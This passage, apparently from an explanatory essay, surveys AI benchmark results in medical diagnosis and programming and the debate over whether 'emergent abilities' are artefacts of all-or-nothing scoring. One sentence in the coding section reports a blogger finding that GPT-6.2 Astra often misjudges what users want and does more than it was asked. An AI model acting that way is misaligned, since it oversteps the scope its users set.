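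The doctors had to work without seeing, examining or questioning the patient, all of which doctors normally rely on. They were also specialists in internal medicine, not emergency medicine. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the urgent decision in an emergency room is often how quickly to treat someone and where to send them, which may not require a diagnosis.

### When the model has to ask

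Someone had already decided what to ask those emergency patients and which tests to run. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft had the models make those decisions too. They turned 304 of the journal's case conferences into exercises that begin with two or three sentences about the patient. The model or doctor can then ask questions, order tests, or give one final diagnosis.

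A second language model has the case file and reveals only what the diagnostician asks for. If the original doctors never ran a test, the model generates a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order. A third model, o3, scores the final diagnosis out of five using a marking guide written by doctors. A score of four or more counts as correct, meaning that the patient's treatment would be largely the same as with the true diagnosis. The team also added up the cost of the tests.

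| Diagnostician | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 generalist doctors (56 newest cases only) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, on a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, several runs combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of suspected diseases, another argues against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to wasteful tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. When it used the panel, it asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

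o3 scored 29 points higher than GPT-4o, which could already do the task about half the time. Part of the gain may come from o3 ordering more tests, though the budget version shows that a model can be just as accurate while spending less. The panel also raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 points with no extra training, and weaker models tended to gain more. A low score therefore partly reflects how a model approaches the task, as well as what it knows.

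The comparison with doctors is much less fair than the one between models. The 21 doctors had a median of 12 years' experience, but 17 worked in primary care, and the journal chooses cases that are hard even for specialists. Nori and colleagues barred the doctors from using search engines, language models and all other online sources of medical information, mainly because the answers are on the internet. In practice, a family doctor would look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient. Even so, the best of the 21 scored 41%, below GPT-4o's score.

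Lifting the ban on references nearly doubled the doctors' score in a later version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026. They scored 36.1%, still less than half of MAI-DxO's 83.2%, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). On 325 cases built from emergency admissions, the scores were 80.3% and 46.8%. The emergency scores are inexact because some official diagnoses in the collection behind these cases were wrong. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of its records corrected the diagnosis in 13, as Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports.

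The invented test results are also a weakness. In one published example, the system ordered a biopsy, a genetic test on the biopsy tissue and leg X-rays to check for a rare disease called Erdheim-Chester. The model supplying the results had the patient's file and the final diagnosis, and it made up a textbook biopsy report that fitted the disease. Real biopsies are often less helpful. Doctors taking the test got the same kind of help, so this inflates everyone's scores and doesn't obviously favour the machine. A more serious weakness is that none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a trivial complaint, so the test cannot measure how often a model would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold.

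### Conversations about health

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests medical advice rather than diagnosis. It has 5,000 simulated conversations, each ending with a question for the model to answer. According to TechRound, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped write it, and its 48,562 marking criteria can add points or, for a bad answer, deduct them. GPT-4.1 marks the answers, and The Decoder reports that it agrees with doctors about as often as doctors agree with one another.

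OpenAI gives these scores for the full test and two selections from it:

| Version of HealthBench | GPT-4o | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test | 32.0% | 41.8% | 59.8% |
| Hard (1,000 difficult conversations) | 0.0% | 7.9% | 31.6% |
| Consensus (only criteria that at least two doctors validated) | 88.7% | 91.5% | 92.8% |

The full test is a better guide than the middle or bottom row alone, and o3 scored almost twice as high on it as GPT-4o. The middle row alone might suggest that o3 had an ability GPT-4o lacked, while the bottom row alone might suggest that hardly anything had changed. GPT-4o's zero is partly a product of how OpenAI built the test, since most models do badly on the hard conversations and penalties can cancel out the points an answer earns. GPT-4o's answers to them were therefore not necessarily worthless.

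Doctors wrote answers to the same kind of question. In September 2024, doctors writing alone scored lowest, but they could improve the answers of the models of the time by editing them. By April 2025, The Decoder reports, GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the doctors without any editing. Length may explain some of that lead. Answers are scored on almost ten criteria per conversation, so a long answer has more chances to earn points than the brief reply a busy doctor might send.

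### Does the skill reach patients?

A common objection is that passing medical tests is not the same as practicing medicine. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, makes a version of this objection in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). He says that AI now passes multiple-choice tests every time, but "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

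The Boston emergency study answers part of the objection, because its records were as untidy as real ones usually are. Adam Rodman, one of its authors, told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the models' skill at diagnosis is not an artefact of neat test cases. He added that this doesn't mean using a model in a hospital would improve patients' care. A model works from what someone has written, whereas a doctor can also examine the patient, hear hesitation in their voice and phone a relative.

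Access to GPT-4 barely improved doctors' diagnoses, even though GPT-4 alone scored much higher than they did. Goh and colleagues ran randomised trials in which some doctors could use GPT-4 and others had only conventional resources, and Brodeur and colleagues reuse the results. On the six diagnostic cases, doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Doctors gained more on the five cases about what to do next, scoring 41% with GPT-4 and 34% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 42%. No doctors in these trials used o1-preview, which later scored 86% on those five cases, so the trials can't show how much doctors would gain from a stronger model.

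In a British study published in *Nature Medicine*, chatbots did not help members of the public identify common medical problems or decide where to get help. About 1,300 people read descriptions of the problems. Some used one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. tportal's *Umjetna inteligencija se loše 'igra doktora'* reports that only about a third of the chatbot users identified the right condition. Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, written by a GP who co-wrote the study, reports that they were less likely to do so than the people without a chatbot, and no better at choosing where to go.

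Yet the chatbots named a relevant condition in the vast majority of cases when the researchers gave them the same descriptions directly. The problems arose in conversation, where people left out important details, the chatbots misread others, and people often failed to notice or remember the correct diagnosis when a chatbot mentioned it. This is the strongest evidence for the objection, though the patients were fictional and better models have since replaced the ones in the study. The GP notes that studies of newer models point to the same problems.

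A medical educator argues in CNA's *Dr ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems* that diagnosis is only half of a doctor's job, and that the other half, choosing a treatment, is harder for AI because several options are usually reasonable and the best one depends on the patient. The rise from 42% to 86% on the five planning cases is some evidence against this, but experts had agreed on a marking scheme for those cases, and there is no such scheme for a real patient's preferences.

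Tests with real patients have only just begun. In October 2026, Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reported on a study in which doctors watched every conversation and could stop it if it became unsafe. They never had to, though they corrected or added to as many as six conversations. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at a single hospital and had no comparison group. With no unsafe conversations among 98, the true rate could be as high as 3%. Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess plan to test MAI-DxO on patients in emergency waiting rooms and compare its assessments with those of independent doctors.

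## How did coding ability rise from GPT-3 to o3?

A computer can grade a program in seconds by running it, so developers have tested far more models on programming than on law or medicine. Programming is therefore the best subject for checking whether an apparent leap between two models disappears when the models released between them are included.

### Writing short functions

HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a set of 164 small programming problems in Python. The model gets the name of a function and a short description of what it should do, and has to write the code. Each problem has about eight automated tests, and an answer counts only if it passes all of them.

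*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the test together with Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on code. Codex had a 90% chance of correctly adding one to every number in a list, a 17% chance of adding up the odd numbers in even positions, and a 0.5% chance of undoing a simple cipher that rotates letters in groups of three.

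Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on its first attempt, and GPT-3 solved none. Greater size did not produce this apparently new ability, because both models had 12 billion parameters (the full GPT-3 has 175 billion). The difference was that Codex had been trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python code. Its earlier training on general text made the training on code faster but did not raise its final performance. GPT-J, an open model with half as many parameters and some code in its training data, scored 11.6%. Chen and colleagues had noticed that GPT-3 could write simple programs, so its score of zero understates its ability.

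They trained Codex in eight sizes on the same code, which shows what size does when the data stay the same:

| Parameters | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 2.0% | 8.6% |
| 25 million | 3.2% | 12.9% |
| 42 million | 5.1% | 15.6% |
| 85 million | 8.2% | 22.4% |
| 300 million | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| 679 million | 16.2% | 41.0% |
| 2.5 billion | 21.4% | 59.5% |
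| 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% |

Each doubling in size added between one and just over three percentage points to the first column, so Codex's programming ability rose gradually, with no sudden jump at any size. Someone who had tested only the smallest and largest models might have thought there was one.

*Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) tested another family of code models, with four sizes from 350 million to 16.1 billion parameters, for sudden gains in bug fixing, translation between programming languages and writing descriptions of code changes. It found none. This is weak evidence against sudden gains, because the method could hardly have detected any. The paper fitted a straight line to the four scores and counted a gain as sudden only if the average error was more than 10 percentage points. Even if the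 three smaller models had scored zero and the largest 80%, the average error would have been just under 10 points.

Later models scored higher on HumanEval. A version of Codex with extra training on self-contained functions reached 37.7%. OpenAI reports 48.1% for GPT-3.5 and 67.0% for GPT-4, and it had predicted GPT-4's results on most of the problems fairly well before training ended. *AetherCode* (2025), which presents a harder benchmark from ByteDance and the research group M-A-P, reports that the best models were above 90% on HumanEval by 2025. These models differ in size, data and training method, so we can't tell from their scores what caused the gains, but the rise from zero to 90% took many steps.

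### Contest ratings

HumanEval is too easy to show differences between the strongest models. Codeforces, a website that hosts timed programming contests, is much harder. Contestants have to invent an algorithm and code it, and their programs must pass a large set of tests within limits on time and memory. The site gives every contestant a rating, and OpenAI estimated ratings for its models by simulating past contests. It published most of them in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025).

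| System | Rating | Percentile among contestants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 260 (older procedure) | below 5th |
| GPT-4 | 392 (older procedure) | below 5th |
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi with a simple filter | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi with its full test-time strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 (early version) | 2724 | 99.8th |

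o1-ioi is a version of o1 that OpenAI trained further on programming for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school pupils. The simple filter discarded any program that failed the sample tests printed with the problem. The full strategy also grouped programs that behaved alike and ranked the groups.

OpenAI's ratings for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are not comparable with those for the later models. For the first two, OpenAI simulated each of ten contests a hundred times and averaged the ratings. The model solved nothing in about half of the simulations, and OpenAI counted each of those as a rating of zero. For the later models, OpenAI worked out where each would have finished among the human contestants and chose the rating that best fitted those places. If GPT-4 solved nothing in half of its simulations, its ratings in the others must have averaged about 780, close to GPT-4o's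 808. In its best contest GPT-4 reached about 1300. The apparent doubling from GPT-4 to GPT-4o may therefore come mostly from the change of method.

The rating rose by more than 1,900 points from GPT-4o to o3. If we count o1-ioi with its full strategy, the systems in between divide that rise into fairly steady steps of 450, 415, 541 and 510 points. But about 400 of o1-ioi's points came from selection methods that people designed for contests, not from a more capable model. Without those methods, the last step, from o1-ioi to o3, is 917 points. So o1-ioi fills part of the gap between o1 and o3, but how much depends on whether a model with elaborate help counts as an intermediate model.

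The steady climb was also fast, with OpenAI announcing o3 only seven months after it released GPT-4o. OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute of o1 or o3, so outsiders can put these systems in order but can't plot their ratings against compute.

### What a rating means for one problem

Codeforces ratings work much like the Elo ratings of chess players. If contestant A has rating R_A and contestant B has rating R_B, the chance that A finishes ahead of B is

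P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

(OpenAI's paper leaves out the "1 +", which must be a misprint, since the probability could then be greater than one.) Two contestants with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one, and 800 points a hundred to one.

Codeforces rates its problems on the same scale, so we can treat a problem as an opponent. Take one rated 2000. For GPT-4o, the difference is 1,192 points, and 1,192 divided by 400 is 2.98. Ten to the power of 2.98 is about 955, so the chance of success is 1 in 956, or about 0.1%. The same calculation for the other systems, and for an easier and a harder problem, gives these results:

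| System | Problem rated 1200 | Problem rated 2000 | Problem rated 3000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (808) | 9% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| o1-preview (1258) | 58% | 1.4% | under 0.01% |
| o1 (1673) | 94% | 13% | 0.05% |
| o1-ioi, full strategy (2214) | 99.7% | 77% | 1% |
| o3 (2724) | over 99.9% | 98% | 17% |

On the problem rated 2000, the first 450 points of improvement make almost no difference, while the 541 points between o1 and o1-ioi turn a probable failure into a probable success. Testing the models on that problem alone would suggest a threshold somewhere above o1. The chance of solving the easier problem rises most between GPT-4o and o1-preview, while the chance of solving the harder one has barely begun to rise by o3. The percentiles also make their largest jump between GPT-4o and o1-preview, and they barely move with o3 because it had few competitors left to overtake.

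OpenAI's results on LeetCode, a site with practice problems for job interviews, also varied with difficulty. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the number of correct answers rose from 12 to 31 out of 41 on easy problems, from 8 to 21 out of 80 on medium ones, and from 0 to 3 out of 45 on hard ones. Only the hard problems show a rise from zero, and even that may not be a new ability, because a model with a chance far below 1% of solving each problem would usually score zero on a test of this size. In 2021, for example, Chen and colleagues found that Codex solved 0.02% of the competition-level problems in one collection on a single attempt.

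The formula describes contests between people, though, and fits individual problems only roughly. It predicts that the early o3 would solve nearly every problem rated 2000, but the model solved three out of five. On one of the two it failed, none of the 1,162 programs it wrote worked. Yet it solved three of the 22 problems rated above 3000, when the formula predicts about one. Problems that are hard for people are not always hard for a model, so the actual improvement on a given problem can come earlier or later than the table suggests.

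### How o3 checks its own work

o1 could already run its programs and test them on the examples in the problem. o3 often went further. When it was hard to tell whether a fast, clever program was right, it wrote a second program that was slow but simple, usually one that tries every possibility. Then it ran both on many small inputs and looked for disagreements. In an example that OpenAI published, o3 generated random strings of up to four letters, ran both programs on each, and found no mismatch.

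Engineers designed the procedure o1-ioi used to check its programs. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, generated 256 test inputs, and grouped the programs that gave the same outputs. OpenAI reports that o3's checking procedure emerged from reinforcement learning, without anyone designing it. o3 reached a gold-medal score at the 2024 olympiad with 50 submissions per problem, while o1-ioi needed 10,000.

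This is better evidence of a change in kind than any of the scores, because o3 approached the work differently. But competitive programmers have long checked fast solutions against slow ones, and discussions of the technique are all over the web, where a model could learn it. Researchers had also already raised GPT-3.5's score on HumanEval to 65.8%, almost as high as GPT-4's, by using automatically generated tests to choose among its answers. Reinforcement learning seems to have added the habit of checking answers without help. OpenAI has not published o3's results without this checking, so we don't know how many rating points it added.

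To calculate o3's rating, OpenAI had the model write 1,162 programs for each problem, ranked them with a learned scoring function, and submitted up to ten. On one problem rated 2600, only six of the programs were correct, but the second one submitted solved it. Ten programs picked at random would have included a correct one about 5% of the time.

### Repairing real software

Contest problems are short and self-contained, unlike most paid programming. SWE-bench Verified is closer to ordinary work. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report or request, along with the project's code from before the change was made, and has to edit the code to resolve it. Tests that the model never sees then check whether the edit works and whether everything else still does.

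o1-preview scored 8.1 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on this test, o1 scored 8.6 points higher than o1-preview, and o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1. The last step is about two and a half times as big as the one before it, and so is the rise in Codeforces rating from o1 to o3. That makes it harder to dismiss o3's gain as a quirk of contest problems. OpenAI gives no score on this test for a model between o1 and o3, so nothing fills in the largest step. o3 also had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and a bigger increase in training should produce a bigger gain even on a smooth curve.

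Reasoning helped more in competitive programming than in everyday software development. Between GPT-4o and o1, the Codeforces rating doubled, and a typical contestant would have gone from beating the model to losing to it. The gain was smaller but still useful on HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 projects that resemble everyday development work. GPT-4o succeeded on the first attempt about 51% of the time, o1-preview 61% and o1 64%.

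### Old problems and new ones

The answers to programming tests are often on the internet, so Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand after finding more than ten public collections of solutions to Codeforces problems. Soon after GPT-4's launch, users reported that it could solve easy Codeforces problems old enough to be in its training data but failed on new ones of similar difficulty. If those reports are right, GPT-4 was partly remembering solutions, and a test made of old problems would have greatly exaggerated its ability. OpenAI based GPT-4's rating of 392 on recent contests, which may be one reason it was so low.

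OpenAI tested the o-series on 12 contests from December 2023 and 2024, all later than the models' training data. It also searched the training data for similar problems and found none of the test problems. The rise from 808 to 2724 is therefore unlikely to come from memorization.

*AetherCode* provides another check for memorization, because its 456 problems come from olympiads and university contests with known dates. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, the best model in its published comparison, solved 35.8% of the 2024 problems and 32.6% of the 2025 problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 22.0% and 8.0%. Gemini's larger drop could mean it had memorized some older problems, but the 2025 problems may also be harder, and there are only 56 of them.

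*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on a test it had put together itself. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all recall some of the tasks or their solutions. Given a fragment of one bug report, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix. It also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. One of them required a setting that the description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes.

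Many of the remaining tasks were broken. Engineers reviewed 138 that o3 could not solve consistently in 64 attempts and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, often tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole test, so a model that solved tasks fairly would be unlikely to score much above 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, mostly because few fairly solvable tasks were left rather than because ability had plateaued.

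### Coding systems in late 2026

Developers have responded with harder tests, and scores have again started low and risen. When SWE-bench Pro came out, Scale Labs found that GPT-5 solved 23.3% of the benchmark's tasks, while the top models were scoring above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. By November 2026 the best result in Scale's standard setup was 61.5%, according to Morph, which sells tools for coding agents. Morph also lists a score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 with a different setup. The two results used different models and setups, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the software around the model.

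Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, has already replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its rankings. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* explains that people wrote DeepSWE's 113 problems for the test, so there are no published fixes to remember, and that the solutions need about 5.5 times as much code as those in SWE-bench Pro. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% in November on FrontierSWE v2, another test of long programming tasks, compared with 56.3% for Fable 5.1 and 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

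All of these scores depend on code passing tests, but a program can pass every test and still be something no colleague would want to maintain. Senior SWE-Bench, from the data company Snorkel AI, also measures quality, including whether the code is bloated and whether it follows the project's conventions. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports that GPT-5.5 passed the tests on 56.8% of tasks but also met the quality standard on only 15.9%. Claude Fable 5 passed the tests on fewer tasks, 46.5%, but met the full standard on 29.1%. Later in July, Claude Opus 5 raised the best score for passing tests to 62.1%, according to Snorkel AI (2026). The quality ranking probably matters more to a company that has to maintain the code.

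The most impressive coding work is now too large for these benchmarks to measure. Starting from an empty folder, Fable 5.2 directed more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build a working operating system. It boots on a laptop and has its own kernel, a login screen, and drivers for the disk, keyboard and network. Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* also reports that the model helped move an important service from Python to Rust, after which the service started about 26 times faster.

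In 2021, Chen and colleagues gave Codex chains of simple text operations, such as converting a string to lowercase and then removing every third character. Each extra operation cut its success rate by a factor of two or three. At that rate, Codex would succeed on a chain of ten less than once in five hundred attempts. An operating system has far more parts that have to work together, but Fable 5.2's agents could test and correct one another's code, while Codex had to get everything right in one go.

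Models have also recently succeeded at some tasks with no obvious answer to copy. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a games console. He could find no public instructions for this. The model read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to operate the lights and the joystick, and wrote six playable games on its first try.

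These systems can still find it harder to work out what to build than to build it. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted and tends to do more than the user asked. Contest problems don't reveal this weakness because they specify exactly what the program must do.

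## Are sudden gains produced by the way ability is scored?

Percentiles on the bar exam, pass marks on the Polish medical exams and single Codeforces problems can all make steady progress look sudden. Scoring may have had a similar effect in the experiments that made "emergent abilities" famous. In 2023, three Stanford researchers argued that harsh scoring had produced most of the reported jumps. Their argument is good, but it shows less about what models can do than many readers concluded.

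### The case for emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues looked for emergence in published results for families of models, each trained by one developer at several sizes in much the same way. In most tests, the prompt contained a few solved examples followed by a new question.

| Ability | Smallest model that showed it | Its training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² |
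| Doing better on maths word problems by writing out a chain of thought | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Beating chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| The same | Gopher, 280 billion, and Chinchilla, 70 billion | about 5 × 10²³ |
| Beating chance on Word in Context | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

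LaMDA and PaLM are Google models, and Gopher and Chinchilla come from DeepMind.

The best-known example of a sudden gain is three-digit addition. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of these sums right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right, and the full GPT-3 got 80%. Loss on general text fell smoothly as the models grew. Ganguli and colleagues compare this contrast to weather, which is harder to predict for a given day than for a whole season.

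Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was at fault, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM later beat chance without that change, using about eight times GPT-3's training compute. I find this the most persuasive case on the list because experts saw flat scores and wrongly concluded that the design needed changing.

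Wei and colleagues also argue that sudden gains matter in practice, because a larger model may have abilities that its developers don't know about, including dangerous ones. Nobody trains a model specifically for these tasks, and nobody has tested every possible task.

Much of the evidence for sudden gains comes from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks compiled by 450 researchers, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* Two members of Wei's team sorted 210 of the tasks by hand. They classed 67 as emergent, of which 25 first rose above chance with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 with PaLM. Scores improved smoothly on almost as many tasks, 58, and no model beat chance on 45. The other 40 fit none of these groups. The sorting depended partly on judgement about what counts as close to chance.

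The thresholds in the table are also less exact than they look. Each is the compute of the smallest tested model that showed the ability, and the tested models were often far apart in compute. The second-largest Gopher model scored about 25% on MMLU, the same as guessing. The largest, which used 43 times as much compute, scored 60%. A model family that improved steadily across that gap would have given the same two results.

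### How steady improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start from a smooth scaling law. Suppose that the loss on each token, −log p, falls as a power of N, the number of parameters. Then p, the probability of the correct token, is

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

where c is a positive constant and α is a negative number. As N grows, p rises smoothly towards 1.

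Now suppose that the correct answer is L tokens long and that the test uses exact match, which gives credit only if every token is right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the chance of scoring is p multiplied by itself L times:

exact match ≈ p^L

A test that gives partial credit could count the wrong tokens instead. On average there will be about

wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

These formulas give very different pictures of the same four models:

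| Chance of getting each token right (p) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, 5-token answer | 3% | 17% | 59% | 86% |
| Exact match, 10-token answer | 0.1% | 3% | 35% | 74% |
| Wrong tokens out of 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Wrong tokens out of 10 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.3 |

For the ten-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 adds about 3 points to the exact-match score, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds about 32. Each increase reduces the number of wrong tokens by two on average. Someone who saw only the exact-match scores might think that the model at 0.7 was barely better than the one at 0.5, and that the model at 0.9 had learned something new.

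Scores can jump suddenly even if the loss follows a perfect power law. Imagine four models, each ten times the size of the one before, whose loss per token falls by two-thirds at each step, from 2.7 to 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. The first model gets all five tokens of a five-token answer right about once in 730,000 attempts. The others succeed 1%, 22% and 61% of the time.

That example assumes that loss on the answers falls much faster than loss on general text. If it fell as slowly as it does on ordinary web pages, the exact-match score would rise gradually over many orders of magnitude of scale. The formula therefore explains how quick improvement on each token produces an even quicker rise in the score, but not why models improve so quickly at arithmetic.

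The independence assumption is also false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. In an appendix, they describe the approximation they use to derive p^L as very rough.

GPT-3's accuracy on addition drops much faster as the numbers get longer than it would if every digit had the same chance of being right. The full model got 80% of three-digit additions right. If each digit is right independently with probability p, then p is about 0.93, and the model should get about 75% of four-digit additions right. Brown and colleagues measured about 25%, and 9 to 10% for five digits. They noticed that the model often failed to carry a one, and longer sums offer more chances to make that mistake, so each digit gets harder to predict as the numbers get longer.

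Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the model only has to pick one option. Suppose a question has two options and three successive models give the correct one probabilities of 0.40, 0.49 and 0.51. The first two models get no marks and the third gets full marks, though it barely differs from the second. The Brier score is smoother. With two options, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct answer, so lower is better. The three models score 0.36, 0.26 and 0.24.

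All-or-nothing scoring explains a sudden gain on a single question, but a benchmark score is an average over hundreds of questions. If models start answering different questions correctly at different sizes, the average rises gradually even with all-or-nothing scoring. The benchmark score jumps only if models start answering many questions correctly at about the same size, and something other than the scoring must explain why that happens.

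### Tests too small to catch rare successes

As with the hard LeetCode problems, a model with a low success rate can score zero on a small test. A model that gets one question in a thousand right will score zero about 90% of the time on a test of 100 questions, but only about 14% of the time on a test of 2,000. Some BIG-Bench tasks are very small. One of the six that Wei and colleagues examined most closely has 32 questions, so each is worth about three percentage points.

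A bigger test can show that an ability was rare in small models rather than absent, but it can't make the later rise less steep. Brown and colleagues already used 2,000 problems for each kind of arithmetic, and a rise from under 1% to 80% is steep whether accuracy starts at zero or half a percent.

Another way to detect rare successes is to let the model try each question many times. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) let small models keep answering each question until they got it right, up to about 100,000 attempts. If the first success came on attempt 5,000, the researchers estimated the success rate as one in 5,000.

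One of their tasks was Emoji Movie, which asks which film a string of emojis represents. Wei lists it as emerging only with PaLM, whose smallest version has 8 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues found that a model with 2.4 billion parameters succeeded 0.26% of the time on a version that left out films whose titles are common words. An ordinary test would probably have recorded that as a complete failure.

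They also used the results to test the theory behind p^L. If the theory is right, plotting log(−log(success rate)) against log N should give a straight line, and a longer answer should shift the line without bending it. The lines were nearly straight for Emoji Movie, a task about dates and the HumanEval programming problems.

On five of eight deliberately strange tasks, the line instead bent towards faster and faster improvement. The other three had gaps in the data because the smallest models never succeeded. Hu and colleagues proved that requiring several correct steps cannot cause such a bend if each step follows the scaling law. The hardest step eventually limits overall success, so progress slows relative to a straight line. All-or-nothing scoring therefore can't fully explain the results on those five tasks, although each had only 20 questions and no model was larger than 2.4 billion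 parameters.

### Rescoring the published results

In the first of three tests of their explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues had models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance on the longer answers jumped. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, and the jump became a steady improvement. With more test problems, even the smallest model did better than chance under exact match.

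Only the scoring changed, so the difference can't come from the models. But OpenAI offered just four sizes at the time: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter model, where Wei and colleagues put the threshold for three-digit arithmetic, was not among them. The largest model was 26 times the size of the next largest, so a line that looks steady gives little evidence about what happens between those two sizes.

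Schaeffer and colleagues next used BIG-Bench. They reasoned that if abilities really emerge, an emergent task should show a jump under any reasonable metric. Yet in Wei's hand-sorted data, jumps appeared under only 4 of the 39 metrics that task authors had preferred, and more than 92% of the jumps appeared under just two, exact match and multiple-choice grade. This pattern would be weak evidence if nearly every task used those two metrics anyway. The stronger evidence comes from LaMDA, whose outputs were public. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored tasks on which its multiple-choice grade had jumped, using the Brier score instead, and the jumps disappeared.

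"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also points out that BIG-Bench offers many chances to find a jump by accident. Its roughly 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families give about 88,000 combinations, which the paper rounds up to a million. A few of these would probably show a sudden rise by chance.

Finally, they deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. They trained networks of different sizes to compress photographs and rebuild them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs rebuilt with an error below a fixed cutoff, the larger networks suddenly seemed to gain an ability that the smaller ones lacked. Networks that recognised handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they had to get several characters right to score.

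The image experiments show that harsh scoring can create an apparent jump where none exists, but whether it created the jumps in language models depends on the arithmetic and LaMDA results. Schaeffer and colleagues could not test PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla because Google and DeepMind kept those models private, so their tests don't cover the Word in Context result or most of the MMLU evidence.

### Wei's replies

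Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, responded to this and other criticism in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (Wei, 2023). He mainly argues that exact match often measures what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it is still wrong, and Wei argues that any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary.

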